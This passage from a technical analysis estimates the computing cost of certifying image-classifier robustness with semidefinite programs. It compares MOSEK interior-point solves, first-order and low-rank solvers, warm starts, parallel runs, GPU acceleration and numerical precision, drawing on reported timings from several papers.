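Maleki and Adibi also report the average time per image at four radii. Dividing each average by the time per class gives the average number of solves per image. The table shows the results using both the 35 minutes stated in the paper and 37 minutes, the mean of the 27 solves listed above for radius 0.1.

| Radius | Certified | Minutes per image | Solves, at 35 minutes each | Solves, at 37 minutes each | Solves per failed image, at 37 minutes each |
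|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 329 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.15 | 84% | 318 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 66% | 296 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 156 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

If solves averaged 35 minutes, the first two rows would require more than nine solves per image, which is impossible, so the average solve time must have been somewhat higher. The last column comes from the formula above, which subtracts nine solves for each certified image and divides the rest among the failures.

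This column is unreliable for the three smaller radii, because each value is a small difference between large numbers. Checking the classes in random order takes at most five solves on average to reach a failure, but these three values are all above five. With a solve time of 39 minutes they drop to between 3.8 and 4.8, so a few slow solves like the one for class 4 would be enough to explain the excess. Some runs may also have continued after a failure, as the run on the 8 did. The value for radius 0.25 is more reliable, since it falls only from 2.9 to 2.6. It corresponds to two or three failing classes per failed image.

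The average time therefore drops at the largest radius because most images fail there, and failed images take less time. Maleki and Adibi give the same explanation, that checking ends "as soon as any adversarial class succeeds". But the total time per certificate rises from 374 minutes at radius 0.1 to 709 minutes at 0.25, because at the larger radius most of the solves are for images that are not certified.

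Running an attack first would have avoided much of this waste. PGD found adversarial examples for 10%, 16%, 28% and 58% of the images at the four radii. If the verifier skipped these images and tried a failing class first on every other image that fails, the average number of solves would fall from 8.9 to 7.9 (11%) at radius 0.1 and from 4.2 to 2.2 (48%) at radius 0.25. Almost all the remaining solves would be needed for the certificates themselves.

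The averages deserve some caution. The paper gives semidefinite running times for a second network, trained against the linear relaxation, that match the first network's to the hundredth of a minute at all four radii. Two separate sets of runs would be unlikely to produce identical times, so it is safer to treat the figures as measurements of one network. The certified shares are all even percentages, which would fit a sample of 50 images. In that case, the 12% of failures at radius 0.1 are six images. The small sample is understandable because 50 images at four radii take 38 days of computing at these speeds.

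### From one image to a test set

Suppose a network gets certificates for 880 of 1,000 test images, based on Maleki and Adibi's 88%, and each solve takes 35 minutes on a machine that solves one semidefinite program at a time.

The certified images need 880 × 9 = 7,920 programs, which take 192 days. The other 120 images need at least 120 programs, if the first class tried always fails, and at most 1,080, if the verifier never stops early, which adds 3 to 26 days. The total is therefore 195 to 219 days, so trying the classes in the best order saves at most 11%. The measured average of 329 minutes per image gives a slightly higher total of 228 days. At that rate, all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set would take more than six years.

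At 25 minutes per class, certifying all 1,000 images in 2018 would have taken up to 156 days of machine time for each network. Running the semidefinite programs on several machines would have produced the result sooner, but the total amount of computing would have been the same.

Skipping misclassified images reduces the total solve time a little. Dathathri and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 97.6% for the network trained with a penalty on its gradients, so about 24 images in 1,000 would need no program. The reduction can be large on a harder dataset. Boyer and colleagues' network correctly classified only 139 of 1,000 images from CIFAR-100.

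### A hundred classes, a thousand classes

If the time per solve stays at 35 minutes, the cost of a certificate grows in proportion to k−1:

| Classes | Programs per certified image | Time per certified image | Time for 1,000 certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5.25 hours | 219 days |
| 100 | 99 | 2.4 days | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 999 | 24 days | 66 years |

Assuming equal solve times is reasonable when only the number of classes changes, because the scores add no rows to the lifted matrix. But datasets with more classes usually have larger images and need larger networks, and both enlarge the matrix. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which alone would give a matrix with about 11 billion distinct entries, compared with 826,255 for the MNIST network. Even one of the 999 programs would be far too big to solve this way, so the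 last row of the table shows only the effect of the number of classes.

Boyer and colleagues measured the time for 100 classes by running two existing semidefinite methods on one CIFAR-100 image. Both methods solve a separate program for each wrong class. On a 64-core machine, one took 92,776 seconds, or nearly 26 hours, and the other took 72,136 seconds, or 20 hours. That is about 16 and 12 minutes for each of the 99 wrong classes. Shorter solves than Maleki and Adibi's are expected, because both methods split the large matrix into smaller ones and the machine had many more cores. The total is still more than ten times what it would be for nine classes. At 26 hours each, the 139 correctly classified images would have taken 149 days, which explains why the comparison uses only one image.

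For a given network size, the total time grows linearly with the number of classes, because each wrong class adds one more program. Boyer and colleagues describe the running time of the faster of these two methods as growing "exponentially" with the number of classes, but their figures don't support that. The method took an average of 906 seconds per image on a ten-class MNIST network and 72,136 seconds on the CIFAR-100 image, an 80-fold increase. The number of wrong classes grew by a factor of 11, and the time per class by a factor of about 7, on a different network with larger images. With the slower method, the time per class fell from about 23 minutes to 16, and the total grew less than eightfold. Early stopping on some of the MNIST images may distort these ratios a little, since it makes the time per class look shorter than it was.

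## How the choice of solver changes the time per class

The 35 minutes per wrong class that Maleki and Adibi measured is specific to one algorithm. Interior-point solvers such as MOSEK reach a very accurate optimum in a few steps, each of which takes a lot of computation. A certificate does not need that much accuracy, because any valid upper bound below zero rules out the class. Other solvers give up some accuracy so that each step takes less computation, or work with far fewer unknowns.

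### What an interior-point step computes

The optimal matrix P usually lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where at least one eigenvalue is zero. An interior-point method approaches it from inside the set. The method adds the term μ log det P to the objective, where det P is the product of P's eigenvalues. The logarithm falls without limit as an eigenvalue approaches zero, which keeps P away from the boundary. The solver then reduces μ step by step. The optima for decreasing μ form a curve, called the central path, that leads to the solution of the original program.

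Write the objective as tr(CP) and the m linear constraints as tr(A_i P) = b_i, using extra variables to turn inequalities into equations. Each constraint has a multiplier y_i, which is its penalty in the dual problem. On the central path,

tr(A_i P) = b_i for every i,  S = Σ y_i A_i − C,  PS = μI

If S has no negative eigenvalues, Σ b_i y_i is a valid upper bound on the margin. This bound exceeds the current objective by nμ, where n is the number of rows in P. For the 784-500-10 network, n is 1,285, so a gap below 0.0001 requires μ below about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

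The equation PS = μI is the difficult one because it multiplies the unknowns P and S. Newton's method replaces it with a linear approximation around the current point and solves for the changes in P, S and the multipliers y. Eliminating the changes in P and S leaves m equations for the m changes in y, with an m × m coefficient matrix whose (i, j) entry is tr(A_i P A_j S⁻¹). The solver builds and factors this matrix, then moves as far as it can while keeping the eigenvalues of P and S positive. In most implementations the equations hold exactly only in the limit, so the multipliers from a run that stops early need a correction before they can be used in a proof.

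### Whether the cost grows as n⁴ or n⁶

*An Optimal-Storage Approach to Semidefinite Programming using Approximate Complementarity* (2019) gives the standard operation count for one step as proportional to mn³ + m²n² + m³ when the solver does not exploit structure in the constraints. The table applies this to the 784-500-10 network, which has 2,285 constraints.

| Part of the step | Count | Operations |
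|---|---|---|
| Multiply each constraint matrix by P and S⁻¹ | mn³ | 4.8 trillion |
| Combine every pair of constraints | m²n² | 8.6 trillion |
| Factor the m × m matrix | m³ | 0.01 trillion |

At 100 billion operations per second, a plausible speed for a six-core processor, these 13.5 trillion operations take a little over two minutes. A 35-minute solve would then take about 16 steps, a reasonable number for an interior-point method. The match is partly luck, because the count omits constant factors and the processor's real speed is unknown, but the order of magnitude is right.

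Papers on verification usually quote much larger figures. Dathathri and colleagues say interior-point methods need n⁶ operations and n⁴ memory. Chiu and Zhang (2023) give n⁶ as MOSEK's worst case in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. For this network, n⁶ is 4.5 × 10¹⁸, so a single step would take 17 months at the speed assumed above. Storing n⁴ numbers would take 22 terabytes. Neither figure is compatible with half-hour solves on an ordinary computer.

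The explanation is the number of constraints. If m grows like n², the m³ term becomes n⁶ and the m × m matrix has n⁴ entries. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) gives these figures for matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries. Matrix completion can involve hundreds of thousands of constraints. In the network program, each pixel adds one constraint and each neuron adds three or four, so m stays below 4n. The time per step is then proportional to n⁴, so doubling the size of the network multiplies it by 16, compared with 64 if it were proportional to n⁶.

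One set of published times fits n⁶ better than n⁴. Zhang used MOSEK on a network with 49 inputs and three layers of 50 neurons, which gives a matrix of only 200 rows. Each solve took 5 to 20 minutes on a four-core processor, whereas scaling down from 35 minutes by n⁴ gives about one second. The reason may be how the program was formulated for the solver. If every distinct entry of P gets its own equation, the time can grow as n⁶ instead of n⁴. The linear system then has 20,100 rows, and factoring it takes about 8 trillion operations, or 80 seconds per step at the speed assumed above.

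Solvers may also be able to improve on n⁴. According to *RepLAB* (2019), a paper on software for exploiting symmetry, when the problem has a favourable structure, factoring the m × m matrix takes the most time if m is much larger than n, and otherwise operations that scale as about n³ do. For the MNIST network, either would take a fraction of a second per step. Most of the network's constraints involve only a small part of P, so a half-hour solve suggests that MOSEK gained little from this sparsity.

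The exponent also determines whether memory or time makes larger networks infeasible. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that an interior-point method would need about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations (neuron values). With one equation per constraint, the m × m matrix would take at most about 13 gigabytes, which a desktop computer can hold. But scaling 35 minutes by n⁴ gives 89 days for a single wrong class, so the running time would still make such a network infeasible.

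Faster interior-point methods have been published for semidefinite programs in general. In *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020), the slowest part of a step usually takes mn² operations for m constraints on an n × n matrix, which is the time needed to read the constraints. *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024) reports steps whose set-up and inner iterations each take about n³ operations, regardless of the number of constraints, for programs whose solutions have low rank. How much time these methods would save in verification is an open question.

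### A dual that any multipliers can satisfy

Dathathri and colleagues' 2020 solver, SDP-FO, works only with the multipliers and improves them by gradient steps. It never forms P or solves the Newton system.

To see how it gets a bound, take the N pixel and neuron values x from a real run of the network, rescaled so that each lies between −1 and 1. Multiply every constraint by a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and add the results to the margin, with signs chosen so that a satisfied constraint never lowers the total. For any real run, the total is then at least the margin. Because the constraints are quadratic, it has the form

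c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½ xᵀH(λ)x

If v is the vector x with a 1 added at the front, the total becomes c(λ) + ½ vᵀM(λ)v, where the matrix M contains g and H. The remaining step is to bound vᵀMv when every entry of v lies between −1 and 1.

Choose a number κ_i ≥ 0 for each entry of v, and let D be the diagonal matrix of these numbers. Then

vᵀMv = vᵀDv − vᵀ(D − M)v

The term vᵀDv is at most Σκ_i, because no v_i² exceeds 1. If D − M has no negative eigenvalue, subtracting the last term cannot increase the total, so the margin is at most c(λ) + ½Σκ_i. If the smallest eigenvalue is −s, adding s to every κ_i repairs the problem:

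m_j ≤ c(λ) + ½ Σ (κ_i + s)

This holds for all non-negative λ and κ. The solver looks for the values that minimize the right-hand side, and the only remaining constraint is that neither can be negative.

With 1,285 entries in v, the repair for an eigenvalue of −0.001 adds 0.64 to the bound, and with 10,000 entries it adds 5. The solver therefore has to bring the smallest eigenvalue very close to zero before the bound becomes useful.

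The same repair turns MOSEK's output into a rigorous bound, since it works for multipliers from any source. This matters for bounds near zero, such as the −0.00028 for class 3 on Maleki and Adibi's handwritten 8. In the rescaled variables, an eigenvalue of −5 × 10⁻⁷ would be enough to push that bound above zero.

### The Lanczos step and the final check

Each gradient step needs the eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of D − M. SDP-FO approximates it with the Lanczos algorithm, which uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. One such product takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. The matrix never has to be stored, so memory use grows linearly with the number of neurons. The work also suits graphics processors. Lu and Yang (2025) show in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* that these processors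 speed up matrix–vector products more reliably than factorisations. With the eigenvector held fixed, SDP-FO computes the gradient with respect to λ and κ, takes a step, and resets any negative value to zero.

The solver starts at λ = 0, with the best κ for that λ. This already gives a valid bound, equal to the one from interval arithmetic on the last layer.

Stopping as soon as the bound is negative saves time only on classes that the relaxation can rule out. For any other class, the bound never becomes negative and the solver runs to its step limit. The solver can't show that the relaxation is unable to rule out the class, because that would require a feasible matrix P with a non-negative margin. With MOSEK, passing and failing classes took about the same time on Maleki and Adibi's network, but with SDP-FO the failing classes take longest. Running an attack first is therefore more valuable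 with SDP-FO.

A bound based on Lanczos is not quite a proof, because the algorithm tends to overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, which makes s too small and the bound too low. Dathathri and colleagues therefore compute the final bound with an exact eigendecomposition. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the two bounds differed by 0.14 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.60 between the bound and the best attack. The exact computation took 5 minutes, while 200 Lanczos iterations took about 0.1 seconds. For nine wrong classes, these final checks alone would take 45 minutes.

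### Results of SDP-FO

On one P100 graphics processor, SDP-FO took at most about 15 minutes per instance for fully connected networks and 3 hours for convolutional ones. An instance is probably one wrong class, because 3 hours is about the length of a single run. At 0.1 seconds per step, the limits for convolutional networks of 60,000 steps on MNIST and 150,000 on CIFAR-10 correspond to 1.7 and 4.2 hours. If so, certifying one image against all nine wrong classes could take up to 27 hours, although most runs finished before the step limit.

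For small networks, SDP-FO is only modestly faster, taking 15 minutes on a graphics processor compared with the 25 minutes MOSEK needed on a four-core CPU in 2018. Its main advantage is that it can handle networks that MOSEK could not. One of them was the convolutional MNIST network with the 88% verified accuracy mentioned earlier, which has about 10,000 activations. PGD gave an upper limit of 95.2% on its robust accuracy.

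Stopping SDP-FO before it reached the optimum loosened its bound only slightly. Dathathri and colleagues compared it with MOSEK on ten images and a small network, using the wrong class that came closest to winning under attack. SDP-FO's bound was on average 0.10 above MOSEK's, which was 0.80 above the margin that the attack reached. An exact solve would therefore have removed only about a ninth of the total gap. The rest comes from the relaxation or from attacks that missed the true worst case.

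Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, a bound propagation method, tightened the bounds on individual neurons and raised verified accuracy on the same network from 83.0% to 91.2%, close to the PGD limit of 93.4%. Most of the improvement over the 82% that Raghunathan and colleagues had certified with MOSEK comes from these tighter bounds, not the solver.

The bounds become looser on larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, SDP-FO certified 39.6% of images for an adversarially trained network with 10,000 activations, while PGD gave an upper limit of 53.8%. For a similarly trained network with 20,000 activations, it certified 32.8% and the limit was 64.0%, so the gap grew from 14 to 31 percentage points. Dathathri and colleagues leave open whether a better relaxation or a better optimiser would close the gap.

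Ueda and colleagues point out that when no feasible P has strictly positive eigenvalues, numerical trouble can be worse for first-order methods than for interior-point ones, because first-order methods do not use curvature information. There may be no finite optimal multipliers, in which case gradient steps approach the optimum very slowly. Ueda and colleagues found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero on benchmark networks with two to nine layers of 100 neurons, regardless of how the networks had been trained. SDP-FO's bounds are still valid in this situation, but they may be far above the optimum.

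### Factoring the matrix

Chiu and Zhang keep P but store it in compressed form as UUᵀ, where U has n rows and only r columns. A matrix of this form can't have negative eigenvalues, so the solver no longer needs to enforce the constraint that takes the most computation. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 985 rows and about 486,000 distinct entries, while U at r = 10 has fewer than 10,000 entries.

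The price is that the problem is no longer convex. At r = 1 it is the original attack problem, and when r equals n it is the full semidefinite program. For values in between, a solver may stop at a local maximum, whose objective value is too low to serve as an upper bound. A certificate therefore requires a separate check:

1. A general nonlinear solver, here Knitro, finds a candidate U together with multipliers for the constraints.
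2. The multipliers define a matrix S, as in the interior-point method, and the verifier computes its smallest eigenvalue.
3. If this eigenvalue is not negative, the multipliers are feasible in the dual. They prove that the candidate is the global optimum, and their bound is the certificate.
4. If the eigenvalue is −γ, a valid bound is still available, but it is worse by γR², where R² is a known limit on the sum of the diagonal entries of P. The eigenvector also shows how to improve the candidate. The verifier adds a column to U, moves a little in that direction and solves again.

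In Chiu and Zhang's experiments, a rank of at most 10 was enough to reduce the gap between the candidate and its bound to about 10⁻⁸. A guarantee can require a rank of about √n and assumes that the solver does not get stuck where a ReLU's weighted sum is exactly zero. If these conditions fail, the bound may be loose, but it is still valid. The certified bound cannot be better than that of the full semidefinite program with the same constraints, because all ranks share the same dual.

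An earlier version by Zhang fixed the rank at 2 and took 15 to 60 minutes per instance on a convolutional MNIST network. It could confirm an optimum only when the solution had rank one.

Chiu and Zhang ran their method on a laptop, on the first 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images for each network. The table shows how many images they certified and the average time per image, using the version of their method with bounds on each neuron. It also shows results for α,β-CROWN, which had a limit of 300 seconds. The ℓ2 radius is the largest change allowed to an image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

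| Training and radius | Not broken by PGD | Low-rank method | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.10 per pixel | 831 | 791 in 87 s | 791 in 2 s |
| Adversarial, 0.15 per pixel | 626 | 484 in 127 s | 535 in 22 s |
| For the linear relaxation, 0.10 per pixel | 868 | 855 in 125 s | 818 in 0.2 s |
| Ordinary, 0.05 per pixel | 401 | 267 in 229 s | 238 in 43 s |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 1.0 | 774 | 762 in 47 s | 672 in 24 s |
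| Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 1.5 | 471 | 411 in 56 s | 248 in 138 s |

The low-rank method runs once for each wrong class. If the average of 87 seconds covers all nine runs, each class takes about 10 seconds. Scaling MOSEK's 35 minutes by n⁴ to a network of this size gives about 12 minutes per class, which would make the low-rank method roughly 70 times faster. The machines and networks differ, and images that fail may take less time, so the real speedup could be quite different. Even if 87 seconds were the time for one class, the low-rank method would be about eight times faster.

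Whether the low-rank method is better than α,β-CROWN depends on the type of perturbation. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the low-rank method certified many more images, and at the larger radius it also took less than half the time. Under per-pixel perturbations, α,β-CROWN was always faster, and on the adversarially trained network it certified at least as many images. Newer work, such as *SDP-CROWN*, tends to change the semidefinite program instead of the solver.

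### Reusing one class's solution for the next

Multipliers found for one wrong class also give a valid bound for the others, so a solver could in principle start each class from the previous solution. This is easy in SDP-FO because its gradient steps can start from any point, and moving from class 2 to class 3 changes c and g but not H.

How good is the bound that carries over? The margin of class 3 is

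f₃ − f_y = (f₂ − f_y) + (f₃ − f₂)

so m₃ is at most L₂ plus the largest possible value of f₃ − f₂. With a suitable increase in κ, the old multipliers give this bound, with f₃ − f₂ bounded by interval arithmetic on the last hidden layer. Suppose L₂ is −0.5 and class 3's score can exceed class 2's by at most 0.3. Then m₃ is at most −0.2, and class 3 needs no solve of its own. If the excess could be 2, the bound would be +1.5. That proves nothing, but the multipliers may still be a better starting point than zeros.

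The increase in κ has to fit the change in the objective. Adding the same amount to every κ_i would usually make the bound too loose to be useful, because it raises the penalty for every pixel and neuron even though only the last layer's coefficients have changed. On the 784-500-10 network, a change of length 0.1 in g could lower the smallest eigenvalue by as much as 0.1, and the uniform increase needed to offset this would raise the bound by as much as 64.

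Neither group reports reusing one class's solution to start the run for another, so the time this would save is unknown. Dathathri and colleagues start their runs from λ = 0. Chiu and Zhang start from the neuron values that a PGD attack produces for each class, and reuse a solution only when they add a column to U.

Interior-point methods are much harder to restart from an earlier solution. A finished solve ends on or near the boundary of the feasible set, and from there the next Newton step can move only a short distance before an eigenvalue reaches zero. *Certifiably Optimal Low Rank Factor Analysis* (2016) notes that such warm starts often do worse than starting from scratch. *QUBO Dual Bounds via SDP Plane Projection Method* (2023) started two interior-point solvers and a first-order method from points far from the optimum and close to it, on optimisation problems with binary variables.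 A close start greatly reduced the first-order method's iterations and running time, but did not help the interior-point solvers in the same way. The first-order method's answers were less accurate, which is acceptable for verification.

Chen, Goulart and Jones (2025), in *A warmstarting technique for general conic optimization in interior point methods*, address this by starting from a point on a central path near the old solution, instead of the old solution itself. They set μ to about the size of the error that the old solution leaves in the new problem's equations. In their tests, which did not involve neural networks, this reduced the number of steps and the running time, but the benefit shrank as the problems differed more.

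Starting from another wrong class's solution may not help if the two classes differ too much. The old P satisfies every constraint of the new program, but the equation that defines S is off by the difference between the two classes' output weights. Suppose the largest entry of that difference is 0.1. A cold start begins at μ = 1, and a solver that stops at 10⁻⁸ has to reduce μ by eight factors of ten. Starting at μ = 0.1 saves roughly an eighth of the steps. Chen and colleagues also assume that strictly feasible points exist, which is often false for deep networks.

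Other work on warm starts is less directly applicable. *Warm-Start Interior-Point Methods for Online Second-Order Cone Programming* (2026) covers sequences of second-order cone programs, a simpler class that Maleki and colleagues solve instead of the full semidefinite program. *Fast, Scalable, Warm-Start Semidefinite Programming with Spectral Bundling and Sketching* (2023) presents a method whose outer loop works with a small set of eigenvectors and accepts warm starts. It uses interior-point steps only for small subproblems. Dathathri and colleagues list spectral bundle methods among the related solvers whose ideas might make SDP-FO faster or more reliable.

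## Processors, memory and running the classes in parallel

The nine programs for an image are independent, so nine machines can take one class each. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. The handwritten 3 that Maleki and Adibi certified took 315 minutes on one machine. Nine such machines would finish in 38 minutes, the time of the slowest class, but they would still use 315 minutes of machine time in total, so renting them by the hour would cost the same.

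One slow class can delay the full set of bounds for an image. For the 8 at radius 0.2, class 4 took 94 minutes and the other eight classes averaged 36. With one machine per class, eight machines would have sat idle for an average of 58 minutes before all nine bounds were ready.

Running the classes side by side also gives up most of the savings from stopping early. On the same 8, class 2 fails after 39 minutes. A single machine that starts with class 2 can stop there, while nine machines running in parallel get the answer no sooner and have used 328 minutes of computing between them by then. For a whole test set, it is better to give each machine its own image and run the classes in order. On nine machines, the 195 to 219 days of computing for 1,000 images would take 22 to 24 days, and every early stop would still save work. Splitting one image's classes across machines makes sense when somebody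 is waiting for that image's result.

### Many threads or many solves

A single machine with several cores can solve one semidefinite program at a time, using all its cores, or several at once with fewer threads each. A thread is a stream of instructions that occupies one core. The better choice depends on how much extra threads speed up a single solve.

In *How many cores can MOSEK effectively utilize?*, a thread on MOSEK's user forum, Erling Andersen (2018) timed two problems that a user had sent in. The larger one took 188 seconds on one thread, 117 on two, 93 on four, 77 on eight and 74 on twelve. These times roughly fit a model in which about a third of the work must run on a single thread, which would limit the speedup to about three times, however many cores are used. Andersen blames memory, which often can't supply data fast enough to keep the cores busy. MOSEK (2025) adds in its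 FAQ that some phases run on only one thread, that splitting a large matrix product into smaller ones makes it less efficient, and that some processors run faster when only one core is busy.

The table applies Andersen's times for the larger problem to nine equal programs on six cores, on the assumption that simultaneous solves don't slow each other down.

| Arrangement | First result after | All nine finished after |
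|---|---|---|
| One at a time, six threads | 77 to 93 s | 700 to 830 s |
| Three at a time, two threads each | 117 s | 352 s |
| Six at a time, one thread each | 188 s | 376 s |

Solving three programs at a time is slightly faster than solving six, because the nine programs divide evenly into threes, whereas six at a time leaves half the cores idle in the second round. Both take about half as long as solving one program at a time. In practice the advantage would be smaller, since simultaneous solves compete for the same memory. Andersen's problems were also not semidefinite, and a semidefinite solve may gain more from extra threads than they did, because large dense matrix products usually split well across threads.

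Running the classes one at a time, with every core on each, takes the longest overall but gives the earliest first result. If an attack suggests that one class will probably fail, the verifier can check that class first with every core and, if it passes, run the other eight in parallel.

MOSEK's *Parallel optimization* describes a built-in function for solving a batch of programs. Its example uses a pool of six threads, with two per program. MOSEK recommends the function for programs made by copying one program and changing some of its coefficients. The nine class programs can be made this way because only their objectives differ.

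Licences can also limit parallel runs. According to MOSEK's *Technical guidelines*, each worker in MATLAB's parallel toolbox needs its own licence, but programs solved in a batch share one. The 2018 and 2026 tests both called MOSEK through YALMIP, a MATLAB toolbox. YALMIP can save each program to a file for the batch function to read, so nine classes would not require nine licences.

MOSEK also advises against using more threads than cores, or several threads on small problems. According to the documentation of GAMS, a modelling system that can call MOSEK, parallel solving brings no advantage on problems that take less than about 60 seconds, a threshold well below a half-hour solve.

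### How many solves fit in memory

Each simultaneous solve needs its own matrices. For the 784-500-10 network, P takes 13 megabytes in double precision, which uses eight bytes per number, and the matrix of the Newton system takes 42 megabytes. Even with several working copies, nine solves fit easily in a laptop's memory. The limit for this network is memory speed rather than size. MOSEK likewise advises that low-latency memory and a good memory controller seem to matter most, followed closely by a fast processor.

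For larger networks, memory limits how many classes can run in parallel. With 10,000 activations, the Newton matrix can take up to 13 gigabytes, so nine parallel solves need up to 115 gigabytes for these matrices alone. A machine with 64 gigabytes could run four at once at most.

The way the user writes the program can matter even more. MOSEK's time and memory grow with the square of the number of constraints that involve the semidefinite matrix, and its FAQ describes a common mistake that creates one equality constraint for every entry of that matrix. Even at about 200 rows, this mistake can stop MOSEK from solving a problem it would otherwise solve in seconds. That supports the suspicion that Zhang's 200-row programs took 5 to 20 minutes because of how they were written. For the 784-500-10 network, the mistake would require a Newton matrix of more than 5 terabytes, so the groups that solved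 that program must have avoided it.

### Four cores in 2018, six cores in 2026

Raghunathan and colleagues reported that solving the semidefinite program with MOSEK took about 25 minutes on a 4-core CPU. Eight years later, Maleki and Adibi reported about 35 minutes for the same program and solver on a 6-core CPU. The longer time does not show that hardware got slower.

Neither paper names its processor, and the number of cores is a poor guide to speed. The papers also omit the version of MOSEK, the number of threads, and the number of programs running at once. The last could matter a lot because MOSEK measures wall-clock time. A solve that has one thread and shares the machine with five others looks slow even if the machine is getting through the programs quickly. Andersen's problems took twice as long on one thread as on four.

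The networks also differ. The 2018 average appears to cover two networks with 500 hidden neurons and the four-layer network, whose matrix is smaller. The four-layer network should take about two-thirds as long as either of the others, based on the operation count for an interior-point step. If the three networks have equal weight in the 25-minute average, the larger two take about 28 minutes each. This adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap.

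The ambiguity of "per example" in the 2018 paper is a bigger uncertainty.

| | If 25 minutes covers one class | If 25 minutes covers all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Time per class | 25 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Time per certified image | 225 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Total for the 2,420 images certified in 2018 | 378 days | 42 days |
| Time per class in 2026, relative to 2018 | 1.4 times as long | 12.6 times as long |

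Two details suggest that it covers all nine. A total of 378 days is a lot of computing for one table of results. The paper also gives 5 minutes per example for the linear program, which has only about 1,300 unknowns on the larger networks. Five minutes is a long time for one program of that size and more plausible for nine.

A cluster of 100 machines would finish 378 days of work in under four days. Building the program in YALMIP may have taken much of the 5 minutes. Thread settings or a busy machine are unlikely to explain a 13-fold gap, so it is still the better guess that the 5 minutes covers one class, though nothing in the 2018 paper confirms this.

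### What a graphics processor can speed up

A CPU has a few powerful cores with quick access to memory. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple cores that do the same arithmetic on large blocks of data. This design suits matrix–vector products better than the factorisations in interior-point methods. Lu and Yang compared CPUs and GPUs on matrix–vector products, using sparse matrices from 383 standard optimisation problems, and found that the GPU's advantage grew in proportion to problem size.

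MOSEK does not use GPUs because, according to its FAQ, they are poorly suited to the sparse linear algebra in a general interior-point solver. This matters less for verification, where P and the matrices derived from it are dense, and GPUs multiply dense matrices very well. But suitable software is hard to find. *GPU-accelerated semidefinite programming for causal games* (Boghiu and Simonov, 2026) notes that CuClarabel, an interior-point solver for GPUs, accepts only small semidefinite blocks of equal size, which rules out a single block of 1,285 rows.

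First-order methods are easier to move to a GPU. SDP-FO, which ran on a P100, mainly computes matrix–vector products. Many other first-order solvers alternate between restoring the linear constraints and removing the matrix's negative eigenvalues, and the eigenvalue step usually takes most of the time. Boghiu and Simonov moved that step to a GPU in SCS, a widely used solver of this kind, for programs from quantum theory. Their version was up to six times faster on large matrices but slower on small ones.

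### Why precision matters

Computing with fewer digits saves time and memory. *SDP bounds on the stability number via ADMM and intermediate levels* (2025) compares double and single precision in a first-order solver. In one case, 600 iterations took 205 seconds in double precision and 114 seconds in single precision, which keeps about seven digits. The final bounds matched only after rounding down to a whole number, which hides small errors and can't be done with a margin as small as −0.00028.

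*Factorization-free Orthogonal Projection onto the Positive Semidefinite Cone with Composite Polynomial Filtering* (2025) times the eigenvalue step alone on a B200 GPU, using matrices with thousands of rows. Switching from double to single precision cut the time by only a quarter, from 0.175 to 0.132 seconds. A method that avoids computing eigenvalues and works in half precision took 0.015 seconds, but its average relative error was about 0.001.

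An error of that size would be too large for most certificates. On the MNIST network, repairing an eigenvalue of −0.001 in the dual adds 0.64 to the bound. This would raise six of the nine bounds for Maleki and Adibi's handwritten 3 above zero, even though all nine were at or below −0.43. Single precision would be accurate enough for that image, though perhaps not for the bound of −0.00028.

A certificate computed in low precision can still be safe, because the verifier can correct the final bound in double precision. A solver can also run mostly in single precision and switch to double near the end, as Boghiu and Simonov's does.

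### General-purpose solvers for GPUs

The most striking results come from low-rank solvers, which compress the matrix as Chiu and Zhang's method does. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024) present one called cuLoRADS in *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU*. They tested it on MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. On an H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, cuLoRADS solved programs with matrices of 10⁷ by 10⁷ in 10 seconds to a minute each.

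Such a matrix would take 800 terabytes to store in full. Han and colleagues note that even 100,000 rows need 75 gigabytes in double precision, nearly all the memory of an H100. Compressed to 16 columns, the larger matrix takes about 1.3 gigabytes. The speed also required new ways to store the constraints and compute with them, because a direct translation of the CPU program ran slower on the GPU than the original did on a CPU.

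Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) report in *cuHALLaR* that a similar solver took 142 seconds to solve a matrix completion problem, with a matrix of more than 8 million rows, to a relative precision of 10⁻⁵. Lu and Yang's survey also lists ALORA among the GPU solvers for semidefinite programs.

A newer solver, *McADMM* (Lian, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), keeps full matrices but splits them into smaller overlapping ones. It makes the overlaps agree by averaging them, which takes much less work than adding equations for an interior-point solver. The GPU version was typically about ten times faster than the CPU version on one group of test problems, but it runs in single precision, and whether it reached its target could vary from run to run. Splitting would not help with a single hidden layer, because each neuron's constraint involves its products with every pixel. It is more promising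 for deep networks, where layers that aren't adjacent share no constraints.

### Why MaxCut times do not predict verification times

MaxCut has one constraint per row, and each fixes a single diagonal entry at 1. In the 784-500-10 program, the equation for one neuron involves up to 785 entries of P, and there are 500 such equations along with many inequalities. The matrix has only 1,285 rows, so the ability to handle millions of rows doesn't help, and a matrix this small may not keep a GPU busy. Solving the nine classes together might use more of the GPU.

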